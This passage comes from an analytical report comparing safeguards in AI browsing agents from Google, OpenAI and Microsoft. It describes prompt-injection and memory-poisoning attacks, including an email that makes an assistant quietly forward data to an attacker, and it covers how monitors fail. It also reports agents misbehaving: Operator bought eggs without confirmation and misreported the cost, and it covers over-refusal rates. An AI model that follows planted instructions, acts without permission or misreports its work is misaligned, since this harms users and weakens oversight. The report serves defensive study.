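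Díaz and colleagues want some of these limits enforced outside the model. A "policy engine", ordinary software with fixed rules, intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. An attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past the engine. Because fixed rules handle context poorly, they add a second layer of AI-based defences, such as small models that look for signs of an attack. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be an attempt to steal data. But they consider these defences inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

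Such rules are harder to write for a browsing agent than the spending example suggests. If an agent has a dedicated "purchase item" tool, the engine can read the price and compare it with the limit. But an agent like Mariner buys things by clicking on web pages, where the same kind of click can place an order or open a photograph. Another system has to work out what the button does before a rule can apply, and that system may be a fallible AI model.

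Mariner followed the principle on observable actions best, with its live views, step lists and replays. Its documentation was thinner, and the MIT AI Agent Index entry for the version built on Gemini 2.0 lists no public specification of how the model was supposed to behave. For human control, the cloud version had confirmation prompts, but Google didn't say whether fixed rules or a model triggered them. The help page mentions no spending limit and no way to restrict a task to particular sites, so Mariner shows little sign of the limited powers that Díaz and colleagues describe.

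Díaz and colleagues also suggest that developers ask whether their agent acts when "the user may not be present to provide oversight". For Mariner, the answer had just changed from mostly no to yes. Working unattended did not in itself put the cloud version in breach of the principles, which allow it if other controls are strong enough. In the abstract of *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) also call the guidance an "aspirational framework", so Google had not committed every product to it.

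In undated guidance, Google Cloud advises businesses to split a job into smaller tasks for several agents if one agent's work becomes too complex for a person to oversee. Each task may then be easier to check, but someone still has to check all of them, which was already the difficulty with ten tasks in Mariner.

### Chrome's safeguards, December 2025

Google came closer to its own principles when it prepared to put an agent into Chrome itself. Parker (2025) described the planned safeguards on 8 December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Writing for the browser's security team, he called prompt injection the main new threat to every browsing agent.

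The agent has to involve the user in three situations, and the check is different in each:

- Before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, Chrome compares the address with a fixed list and requires confirmation.
- Before it signs in to a site with a password saved in Google Password Manager, the user must agree. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.
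- Before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does something else of consequence, it "will try to pause". It then asks for permission or has the user carry out the step.

The word "try" matters because the check for purchases and messages can miss them. Parker refers to improving its accuracy "like our other safety classifiers", which implies that a model has to recognize when the agent is about to buy or send something. A list of bank addresses can be incomplete, but it works the same way every time, and text on a web page cannot stop it from matching an address. Purchases are the only kind of action that Google had said since the first prototype would need confirmation, and they still depended on the least certain of the three checks.

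Chrome also has a form of automated approval. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, examines each action the first model proposes and vetoes it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the first model has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The critic supplements the confirmation prompts.

Shavit and colleagues had feared that an attack could hijack the critic along with the agent. To prevent this, Google shows the critic only a summary of the proposed action and none of the unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. The drawback is that the critic has less context. If a user asks for a T-shirt and a planted review steers the agent to an overpriced one, "add T-shirt to cart" still matches the request. The critic should be better at stopping an agent that abandons the shopping and opens the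 user's email.

Another layer limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant sites, again without seeing untrusted web content. In the full design, some sites are read-only, while the agent can also click and type on others. For example, it could collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket on a grocer's site. This applies the principle of limited powers to browsing, and should make it harder for a hijacked agent to carry data from the user's bank to an attacker's site. But Parker acknowledged that the first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks.

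Chrome also scans every page the agent sees for prompt injection, and shows the user a log of each step with the option to pause, take over or stop. Google tests these defences with automated attacks and measures the attack success rate after engineering changes. Parker did not publish the rate, so outsiders cannot tell from his account how effective the layers are together. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

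### Auto browse and the end of Mariner

Seven weeks later, on 28 January 2026, Google launched the agent as "auto browse". According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), the agent could shop for users or compare prices across airline and hotel sites, and testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill in forms.

The active-tab rule did not return. It is not among the safeguards Parker described, and the Chrome redesign that came with auto browse encouraged people to multitask. PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone* describes a Gemini side panel that stays open across tabs, so that users can keep their main work in one tab and handle a separate task in the panel. The agent also moved from the separate machine used by Mariner's cloud version back to the user's own browser, where the user may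 be logged in to many accounts.

Google warns in its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that the agent might complete a purchase without the user's permission, report that a task is done when it is not, or send the user's Gmail messages to an external service without their knowledge. The page gives no failure rates, but its warning about purchases means that the confirmation prompt does not guarantee the agent will get permission before buying something.

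Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026 without prior warning, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Google's landing page referred users to Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Roth wrote in *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (2026) that the experiment continued in Gemini Agent and in AI Mode, part of Google's search engine. Many of Mariner's features were also going into the Gemini API, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Companies that build agents on that API become system deployers, as Anthropic's customers had been since October 2024.

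## OpenAI's Operator, January 2025

On 23 January 2025, the month after Google announced Mariner, OpenAI released its first browsing agent, Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it as a research preview, open at first only to American subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Subscribers could ask it to order groceries, book a restaurant or fill in a form. Willison called Operator "much more of a product" than Anthropic's agent because OpenAI ran a Chrome browser in the cloud for its users, while Anthropic's customers had to supply their own computer.

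OpenAI was therefore both model developer and system deployer, and could not leave the safeguards to another company. It also had people who knew its guidance, since the system card credits Sandhini Agarwal, Lama Ahmad, Alex Beutel and David Robinson, who had all co-written the 2023 white paper. The card gives test results for most of Operator's safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor Google had done for its first agent.

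### Sorting by severity and reversibility

OpenAI began by separating tasks, which are what the user wants done, such as buying shoes, from actions, which are the steps toward it, such as searching, opening the checkout page and paying. It rated both by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result.

OpenAI's policy let Operator complete purchases, send emails and delete calendar events if it asked the user first, because a mistake such as buying the wrong shoes would be annoying but not disastrous. Operator was supposed to refuse tasks that were too risky even with a confirmation prompt, such as buying or selling stocks.

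This is close to what the white paper recommended. But the rating applies to a kind of action, so it doesn't account for the details that determine the harm. One of the worst mistakes in OpenAI's tests came from an action that looks harmless, setting a calendar reminder. The reminder was to take medication, and it had the wrong date.

### Confirmation prompts

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation and also told it to do so in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's task. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier hijacked Claude's computer use, obtained a copy of the prompt. Willison (2025) published the main passages in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

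The prompt tells Operator to ask the user before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as submitting a purchase, deleting something, making an appointment or sending a message. It also tells Operator not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. If a user orders groceries, Operator should search the shop and fill the cart without asking, then ask once before it submits the order.

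This is a sensible response to the risk, raised in the white paper, that users will approve actions without reviewing them. Operator asks once per order instead of once per item, when the user can check the whole order. In an example from the system card, Operator has drafted an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. The draft is open in the browser, so the user can read exactly what will be sent.

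However, an intermediate step can have effects too. A website may receive an address as soon as someone types it into a form, before they press "submit". OpenAI's current developer guide, *Computer use*, counts typing sensitive data into a form as sharing it and advises asking the user first. The passage on confirmations in Operator's system prompt did not make this exception.

### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

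To find out how often the model made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe:

- It sent an email to the wrong person.
- It removed labels from emails in bulk, in two separate cases.
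- It set the medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

Keegan's *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer* described this as a consequential mistake 13% of the time. That is too harsh, since most of the errors were easy to fix and users never had the unprotected version. But with a sample of only 100 prompts, even a representative one, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

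OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain how it arrived at this figure. In a separate test, it gave the finished model 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action and measured how often the model asked for confirmation when it should have. The average was 92%.

The two percentages are so close that OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever Operator asked for confirmation. If so, the 90% figure depends on users always noticing what is wrong. They would probably spot the wrong dish in a food order, but might well approve a reminder with the wrong date. It is safer to treat 90% as an upper limit.

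The recall figure also doesn't count unnecessary prompts. A model that prompted the user before every click would have 100% recall but be unusable. OpenAI did not publish how often Operator prompted users unnecessarily, and people may stop reading the prompts if this happens often. OpenAI also did not break down the 92% by category, so recall could have been much lower for some kinds of action.

### The $31 eggs

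Operator soon failed to prompt Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler before making a purchase. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to grocery services that had credit cards on file so that Operator could search them. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase.

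Fowler had asked Operator only for a search, but it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without requesting confirmation. The tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator incorrectly reported the total as $19.68.

OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The company was looking into why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, and had begun to make the confirmation requirements stricter. One purchase is not enough to establish how common the failure was, but a recall of 92% means that Operator also failed to ask in some of OpenAI's own tests.

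The other safeguards did not help. Operator was supposed to hand over the browser when a site needed payment details, but Instacart already had the card on file. Watch mode should have stopped Operator when Fowler left, but apparently it did not cover the grocery site. The only remaining safeguard was for the model to ask Fowler first, and it had already misunderstood the request.

A payment system can instead make the check itself, so that it does not depend on the model prompting the user. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino version of its release notes, describes a wallet launched in November 2026 in which users review each purchase and authorize it with their face or fingerprint before the agent pays.

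Even when Operator asks, its question may be misleading. Fowler also had it look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The provider's page listed the plan as "-$13", meaning $13 less than the current price of $68, but Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler noticed by checking the browser window. A user who relied on Operator's description could have approved the change and paid about four times as much as expected.

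### Takeover mode and watch mode

In takeover mode, the user controls Operator's browser directly. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. OpenAI says that Operator does not take screenshots or collect what the user enters in this mode.

This keeps the password out of the model's input, so the model cannot repeat it later, even in response to a prompt injection. That is better than putting the password in the prompt, which Anthropic told developers to do. Users could also take over at any other time and log out of every site with one click. These controls cover part of what the white paper meant by interruptibility.

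Takeover mode protects the user's password but not the account. Once the user has logged in to their email and handed back control, Operator can read and send messages as the user can, and it starts taking screenshots again. According to Futurism, OpenAI could store these screenshots for up to 90 days, even if the user deleted them. Anthropic's default retention period for computer use was 30 days.

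Watch mode applies to sites where a mistake could be especially serious, such as email. It pauses Operator when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The user then sees a notice naming the site and can keep the task paused or return to monitor it.

On other websites, the user could leave while Operator worked. OpenAI suggested running several tasks at once, such as ordering a personalized mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on another site. Watch mode is a reasonable compromise between letting the user leave and Mariner's active-tab rule, because it requires close supervision only where it is most valuable. Its weakness is that OpenAI has to decide in advance which sites are sensitive, and a mistake on a grocery site with a saved card can also cost the user money.

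Watch mode also cannot detect whether the user is paying attention, since someone can keep the page open and move the mouse now and then while talking on the phone. OpenAI published no test of how many mistakes people catch, which left open the white paper's question of how to measure human oversight for watch mode.

### Refusals and blocked sites

Operator was supposed to refuse harmful requests, such as buying illegal goods, as well as legitimate requests that OpenAI considered too risky for an early agent, such as making banking transactions or deciding on a job application.

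OpenAI tested harmful requests both at the start of a conversation and partway through. Operator refused 97% of requests involving illicit activities or transactions in regulated goods, and all searches for sensitive personal data. On a set of artificially generated examples, it declined 94% of the legitimate but risky tasks it was meant to decline. At that rate, it would attempt about one in seventeen such tasks, though it should still ask for confirmation before the final step.

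In the system prompt, OpenAI also instructs Operator to refuse tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guessed that OpenAI included lyrics because the music industry is quick to sue, which would mean this restriction protects OpenAI more than the user.

OpenAI also blocked Operator from visiting certain websites, including many gambling and adult sites and retailers of drugs or guns. A blocklist does not rely on the model's judgement, so it still works if a user or a malicious page has manipulated the model. But it can cover only sites that OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI said that automated checkers also reviewed conversations for misuse in real time and could issue warnings or block a request.

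These restrictions also led Operator to refuse harmless requests. On a standard test developed for ChatGPT, Operator wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator refused too much and said it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. Because the test was made for a chatbot, it does not show how often Operator refused ordinary tasks such as shopping. On a separate test of agent tasks that OpenAI reported in May, the rate of wrongful refusals was 30%.

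### Defences against prompt injection

OpenAI trained the model to resist prompt injections and told it in the system prompt to ignore instructions on the screen. OpenAI tested these mitigations on 31 scenarios that had succeeded against earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations and in 47% with only the system prompt instructions. The final model was susceptible in 23%, or about seven scenarios.

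OpenAI chose the scenarios because they had worked before, so the 23% figure does not measure how often attacks would succeed against someone browsing the web. The figure could also be too low, because engineers had already seen these attacks when they improved the model, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning.

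The system card also shows a case that OpenAI counts as a success. The user asks Operator to check their email, and it finds a message titled "Instructions for OpenAI Operator: Open this email immediately", which contains instructions to take a survey. Operator stops and asks the user before following the link, but it describes the email as coming from the user and the survey as something the user requested. The attack has not succeeded yet, but the user has to recognize it from a misleading description.

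External testers in twenty countries also tried to get around the safeguards. OpenAI advised them to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes built mock websites and email accounts for their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that testing this way might not reveal the worst that could happen on the open web.

### The monitor and its false alarms

Operator also had a second model that monitored the screen for prompt injections. When it detected a possible injection, it paused the task and asked the user whether to continue. The user made the final decision, so this was not automated approval.

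OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attacks from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break the system. The monitor caught all but one, a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. OpenAI also ran the monitor on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it raised a false alarm on 46, or about 0.34%.

OpenAI could update the monitor easily. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, the company raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. But the 99% applies to attacks that OpenAI already knew about, and a monitor can miss a fifth of attacks until someone discovers them and adjusts it.

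Even with a false alarm rate of 0.34%, how far users can trust an alarm depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one screen in 10,000 contains an attack. Among a million screens, 100 would contain one, and the monitor would catch about 99 of these. It would also raise about 3,400 false alarms on the other 999,900 screens, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

The general formula is:

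share of alarms that are real = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of screens that contain an attack, r is the monitor's recall, and f is its false alarm rate. The table uses OpenAI's test results for r and f, but the values of p are assumptions because OpenAI did not publish how often real users encountered attacks.

| Screens with an attack | Attacks caught per million screens | False alarms per million screens | Share of alarms that are real |
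|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,870 | 3,323 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 987 | 3,353 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,356 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,357 | 0.3% |

OpenAI reports that the monitor had a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of its alarms were real, on a test set with many attacks. At the false alarm rate from normal use, precision would be 90% only if about 3% of all screens contained an attack.

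False alarms would still be fairly rare for any one user, about one in every 300 screens. If a task takes 50 screens and the alarms are independent, about 15% of tasks would have at least one. The greater danger is that users learn to ignore them. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, there would be 34 false alarms for every real one, and users who had clicked "continue" many times without consequence might do the same during an attack. OpenAI could have made the monitor less sensitive, but then it would have missed more attacks. Because one successful attack can do so much harm, erring towards false alarms seems right, as long as users continue to take them seriously.

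The two defences probably don't fail independently, because both are AI models that look at the same screen, and a competent attacker would look for text that fools both. If their failures were independent, and attacks fooled the model 23% of the time while the monitor missed 1.3%, only about 0.3% of attacks would get past both. OpenAI notes that many of its layers rely on machine learning and that making such models robust against attackers is still an unsolved problem.

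### Reliability, speed and patience

OpenAI gave users some idea of which tasks suited Operator, as the white paper had recommended. It published the results of a few tasks that it had run ten times each. Operator created a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist every time, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times. It found a concert hall in London eight times when given detailed hints about how to use the website, and three times when given less specific instructions.

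On OSWorld, where Claude had reached 22% in October, Operator's model scored 38.1%, far below human performance. The prompt OpenAI published for one of these tasks includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." On that task at least, OpenAI tested the agent without its main safeguard. It did not publish how many tasks users completed with confirmation requests in place, or how long those tasks took.

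The model's weaknesses also limited its potential for serious misuse. OpenAI tested whether it could help design biological threats or acquire money and computing power for itself. The model succeeded at 1% of the biology tasks and struggled with code. It often misread long strings of characters, such as passwords for online services, because it copied them by sight instead of using copy and paste. OpenAI rated both risks as low.

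Early users complained mainly about speed. Futurism quoted one who called Operator "simply too slow", and Keegan called it "very, very" slow. Requests for confirmation were probably not the main cause, since the model had to take a screenshot and reason about it before each action. But they made the slowness more annoying, because the user could not leave and come back to a finished task. Futurism argued that having to approve important actions undermines the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf. Fowler considered the constant pauses for logins and other information one of Operator's biggest limitations.

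Yet the user Futurism quoted also complained that Operator failed to ask for help when it clearly needed it. To fix that, Operator needed to get better at recognizing when it was about to make a mistake, rather than prompt users more or less often. Recognizing a coming mistake is difficult for the same reasons that Operator makes mistakes.

OpenAI expanded access to Operator gradually. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that Operator reached countries including Australia, India and the United Kingdom in February and the European Union in March, but was still available only to Pro subscribers. This limited how many people a new problem could affect while OpenAI worked on it.

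### The API release, March 2025

On 11 March 2025, OpenAI made Operator's model available to selected developers through its API, under the name computer-use-preview. These developers could build their own agents with it, as Anthropic's customers had been doing with Claude since October 2024. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) suggests uses such as testing web apps and entering data into old business software.

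OpenAI considered this riskier than Operator and added a section to the system card to explain why:

- Developers could change the system message, which made it easier to get the model to do things its policy prohibited.
- The model could now operate a whole computer and not just a browser. It was less used to this and made more mistakes, and a successful prompt injection could do more damage.
- Developers could run it at scale, for instance to send spam or commit fraud.

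OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation and had also instructed it to do so in Operator's system prompt. A developer could leave out that instruction or replace it with the opposite. The training still had some effect, but OpenAI's testers found that mistakes and misuse remained possible. OpenAI called careful oversight by developers "essential".

OpenAI did carry over some protection. When an action looked like the result of a prompt injection or involved a sensitive website, the API attached a safety check to it. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, a company that provides browsers for agents, explains that the action does not go ahead until the developer's program acknowledges the check by sending back its ID. The program can show the warning to a person first, but it doesn't have to.

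Steel's example program acknowledges every check automatically. According to the guide, developers should turn this off for real products and have a human approve each check. If a developer forgets, the agent ignores every warning it receives. In Operator, the same kind of warning would have paused the task until the user responded.

OpenAI had passed several of its practices to developers, as Anthropic had done five months earlier. It also gave them a program for running the agent in a container, increased its own monitoring for misuse, and recommended human oversight for tasks outside the browser. But OpenAI did not list Operator's watch mode or takeover mode among the API's safety measures, so developers who wanted them had to build their own.

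OpenAI now gives developers more detailed advice, but following it is still optional. The advice divides actions into those the user should perform personally, those that need confirmation every time and those the user can approve in advance. Some of the rules have changed since Operator. For example, the user used to have to take over to solve a CAPTCHA, but an agent may now do it after asking the user.

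### The switch to o3 and the end of Operator

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at length. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had rerun several of the January tests:

| Test | January model | o3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptible to prompt injection | 23% | 20% |
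| Refused requests for illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Wrongly refused harmless agent tasks | 30% | 13% |

The fall in wrongful refusals is the clearest improvement. The new model also refused more of the harmful requests, so it had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more permissive. It also prompted the user for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set. Fowler had not received such a prompt, and a perfect test score does not guarantee that the prompt will always appear.

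Progress on prompt injection was much smaller. The difference between 23% and 20% on 31 scenarios is about one scenario, which could easily be chance. OpenAI had not changed the monitor, which it described as the primary layer of defence.

The new model also appeared far more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, the addendum reports a score of 0.97 for the new model and 0.37 for the old Operator. But in January, OpenAI had reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for ordinary GPT-4o. Unless OpenAI had changed how it calculated the score, the addendum seems to compare the new model with GPT-4o instead of the old Operator, which would make the improvement look about twice as large as it was.

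The API version continued to use GPT-4o instead of the new model, so users of developers' agents got neither these improvements nor watch mode. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down computer-use-preview on 23 July 2026.

Operator lasted just over seven months. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released a new product that included Operator's browsing features (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*, 2025), and the standalone Operator site closed at the end of August.

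## Microsoft's Copilot agents, 2025

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several agents, whereas OpenAI ran Operator as a single product for its own subscribers. The Copilot agents differ in who decides whether the agent asks permission before acting. Businesses build their own agents in Copilot Studio. Copilot Actions is a consumer agent that books and buys things on the web. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing versions of it in the Edge browser and Windows 11.

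Copilot Studio involves more people than the three parties in OpenAI's white paper. Microsoft runs the platform, but an employee of the customer builds the agent. Microsoft calls this employee the maker. An administrator at the same company can limit what makers build. Microsoft, the maker and the administrator share the role of system deployer, and the user may be a colleague who had no say in how the agent works.

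| Product | Asks before acting? | Who sets the rule | What separates it from other systems | Record of its work | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents (Copilot Studio) | Only if the maker arranges it | Maker | Can use only the actions the maker adds | Step-by-step activity page | Maker adds the trigger; administrator can block it |
| Computer use (Copilot Studio) | Sometimes, by email | Maker | A machine the maker chooses | Screenshots and action logs | Maker adds it; administrator can block it |
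| Copilot Actions on the web | Before purchases, bookings and emails | Microsoft | Browser on a virtual machine in the cloud | Replay of each step | User starts each task |
| Copilot Actions in Edge | On sensitive or seemingly unrelated sites | Microsoft; user can require approval for every site | Restrictions inside the user's browser | None described at launch | Off |
| Copilot Actions in Windows | "May" ask before sensitive steps | Microsoft; user controls access to folders | Separate account and Windows session | Actions run under the agent's own account | Off; only an administrator can turn it on |

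### Twenty-seven kinds of failure

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. The paper, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 kinds of agent failure. According to Microsoft's announcement, the team drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents and interviews with outside developers.

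Two of the 27 concern human approval. An attacker can make an agent repeatedly request approval for a malicious action until the user stops reading the requests and accepts one. Even without an attacker, a request may contain too little information. In one example, an agent is about to send a sensitive document to several addresses but asks only whether it may send an email. The user agrees without knowing who will receive the email or what it contains.

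OpenAI's white paper had raised both worries in 2023. Bryan and colleagues add that meaningful consent has long been hard to obtain in software. They cite cookie banners and attacks in which a thief who already has a password sends login requests until the account's owner accepts one.

Most of the controls they recommend need no attention from the user. Each agent should have its own identity, with its own permissions and audit trail. Fixed code should control which tools and data the agent can use in a given situation, and the agent should have access only to the parts of its environment that it needs. But they don't list actions that always require approval, and they leave developers to weigh each control against how much it would limit the agent's usefulness.

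### Autonomous agents in Copilot Studio

A month before the taxonomy appeared, Microsoft released agents that can start work without a user. They became generally available to Copilot Studio customers in March, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025). One of its examples is an agent that orders equipment whenever a new employee joins a department. Microsoft wrote that "manual checks" were no longer needed, probably meaning checks for events rather than checks of the agent's work.

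According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger registers an event, such as a new file in OneDrive or the end of a ten-minute timer, and sends the agent a message with details of the event. The maker can add instructions for handling it. The agent then chooses from the actions the maker has given it. Microsoft recommends fewer than 15 actions in a row because complex agents may not complete longer sequences reliably.

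Makers can use the setting "Ask the end user before running" to have an agent ask for confirmation before it uses a particular tool. The setting is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*. Microsoft recommends turning it on for sensitive or regulated work and whenever the agent changes something on the user's behalf. These cases cover a large share of what agents are for, so the default is hard to reconcile with the advice.

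The setting also relies on the chat with the user, and if an event started the agent, there may be nobody to answer. Microsoft tells makers that an agent can run autonomously only if none of its actions require a user's input for authentication. If the agent can't get information it needs, it can't continue the session. The white paper's default of asking the user when a request is unclear also doesn't work when nobody is there to answer.

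Microsoft advises makers of autonomous agents to require a person's approval for high-stakes tasks, but leaves them to set this up. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed a step that lets an agent request information from a named person, so a maker who wants approval must decide in advance whom the agent should ask. A maker who doesn't set up approval can leave the risky action out or let the agent take it unsupervised, in which case people can review it only in the activity record.

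### Whose permissions, and whose instructions?

When an event triggers an agent, there is no user whose permissions it can use, so the trigger can use only the maker's credentials. If a manager builds such an agent and shares it with the team, colleagues may be able to use it to see data or take actions meant only for the manager. Microsoft warns makers about this before they publish the agent, and administrators can block event triggers.

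A stranger can also cause the event that starts an agent. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent adds information from incoming emails to a database, so anyone who can email the right address can start the agent and supply some of the text it reads. Microsoft advises makers to check the sender or look for specific keywords before the agent acts. These checks should stop many unwanted emails, but not a malicious one from a trusted colleague's hijacked account.

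Bryan and colleagues tested how one email could affect an assistant that processed mail by itself. They built the assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a memory for storing and looking up facts. The first email contained an ordinary question about software documentation and a request to "quietly forward" all future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the request as if it were a new office procedure.

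Ten of the emails that followed were harmless questions about code. The assistant forwarded its replies to the attacker in four cases, and in the other six it had not checked its memory before responding. The researchers then told it to check its memory before every reply, as a developer might do to make it more helpful, and the attack success rate rose to over 80%.

The test was small and didn't use a Copilot product, but it shows how an unattended agent can keep leaking information after a single injection, even when all the later emails are innocent. Reading those later emails more carefully wouldn't help. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside validation before the assistant stores anything in memory, which would bring back some of the supervision that autonomous agents are meant to make unnecessary.

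### Computer use for businesses

In April 2025, Microsoft announced a computer use feature that lets Copilot Studio agents operate websites and desktop programs (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Announces 'Computer Use' Automation in Copilot Studio*, 2025). It began as a research preview, and Microsoft later opened a public preview to customers with US-based environments. People building agents could choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

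By default, the agent could use any website or application. Makers could set an allowlist, which prevented the agent from acting on other sites and applications but not from opening them. In an example from Microsoft's computer use documentation, an agent restricted to microsoft.com can still open Bing but can't click on anything there. The allowlist should limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it protects less against the hijacking itself, because the agent may still read malicious text on a page outside the list.

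Microsoft also recommended a dedicated machine and an account with few permissions, but it left these precautions to the maker, much as Anthropic had with its API. By default, the agent again used the maker's credentials, so anyone using a shared agent could act with the maker's access on that machine.

When the agent needed confirmation or more information, it could pause and email a reviewer, who typed "Yes" or "No". If nobody answered before the deadline, the run stopped. This rule is sensible for an unattended agent because a missed email causes a delay instead of an unwanted action.

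Microsoft explains that the agent's emails requesting human review depend on "probabilistic AI model behavior" and may not come when a person would want them. It tells customers not to rely on human review as a fail-safe. A reviewer other than the person running the agent would probably be unable to see what the agent had been doing, and so couldn't properly check the request.

Microsoft's sample instructions also encouraged makers to let agents act without approval. In the sample for copying invoice details into a form, the agent is told to submit the form with "no confirmation needed". In another tip, Microsoft suggests adding "No need to ask for permission." Skipping approval may be reasonable for routine data entry, and the white paper allows people to override most defaults. But an invoice can lead to a payment, and Microsoft doesn't explain in the samples when makers should leave these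 instructions out.

According to Microsoft's description of its monitoring tools, customers can replay a session from screenshots and see each action with its time and screen coordinates, the credentials the agent used and how often it asked a person for help. A company could compare those requests with the mistakes it finds in the replays to estimate what share of the agent's mistakes human review catches on its own tasks. In a presentation on the public preview, Microsoft said that only the agent's owner could open the screenshots and messages saved in the agent's history. Administrators had separate audit logs and could disable computer use across the organization.

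### Copilot Actions on the web

Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for consumers at its fiftieth-anniversary event in 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot can now book dinner reservations or buy gifts* reported that Copilot would never book or buy anything without the user's confirmation. Microsoft's own product page, *Copilot Actions*, was more cautious. It describes an early version open to paying subscribers in the United States and states that Copilot "at this time" will not make important decisions on its own.

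Microsoft lists buying an item, booking a reservation, sending an email and deleting a calendar event as examples of actions that need the user's attention. These closely resemble the actions that OpenAI had Operator ask users about. On certain websites, Copilot asks the user to take control of the browser, as Operator did in takeover mode. Microsoft sets these rules, and its help page does not mention a way for users to change them.

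The agent uses a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, so it cannot access passwords saved on the user's computer. Users can pause or cancel a task and replay its steps afterwards. Microsoft keeps screenshots for up to 30 days, or until the user deletes the conversation.

A later version became available outside the United States, except in the European Economic Area. On its help page, Microsoft warns that Copilot may misinterpret instructions, make significant mistakes or be deceived by text hidden on web pages, and tells users to monitor it closely at all times. Microsoft gives no figures on the page for how often Copilot asks when it should or how often it resists an attack, though OpenAI had published both for Operator.

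### Copilot Actions in Edge

On 23 October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of the agent in its Edge browser. The agent now worked in the user's own browser instead of a separate one in the cloud. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), published the same day, acknowledges that researchers, including Microsoft's own, had already demonstrated prompt injections that took control of early browsing agents. Windows Central (2025) noted that the feature was off by default.

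In the standard "Balanced Mode", the agent could visit only sites on a list Microsoft chose, unless the user approved another. "Strict Mode" required the user's approval for every site. Balanced Mode was a much tighter default than Copilot Studio's, which let business agents use any site unless the person building the agent set a limit. Microsoft may have expected businesses to manage the risk themselves, although not everyone who builds these agents is a security expert.

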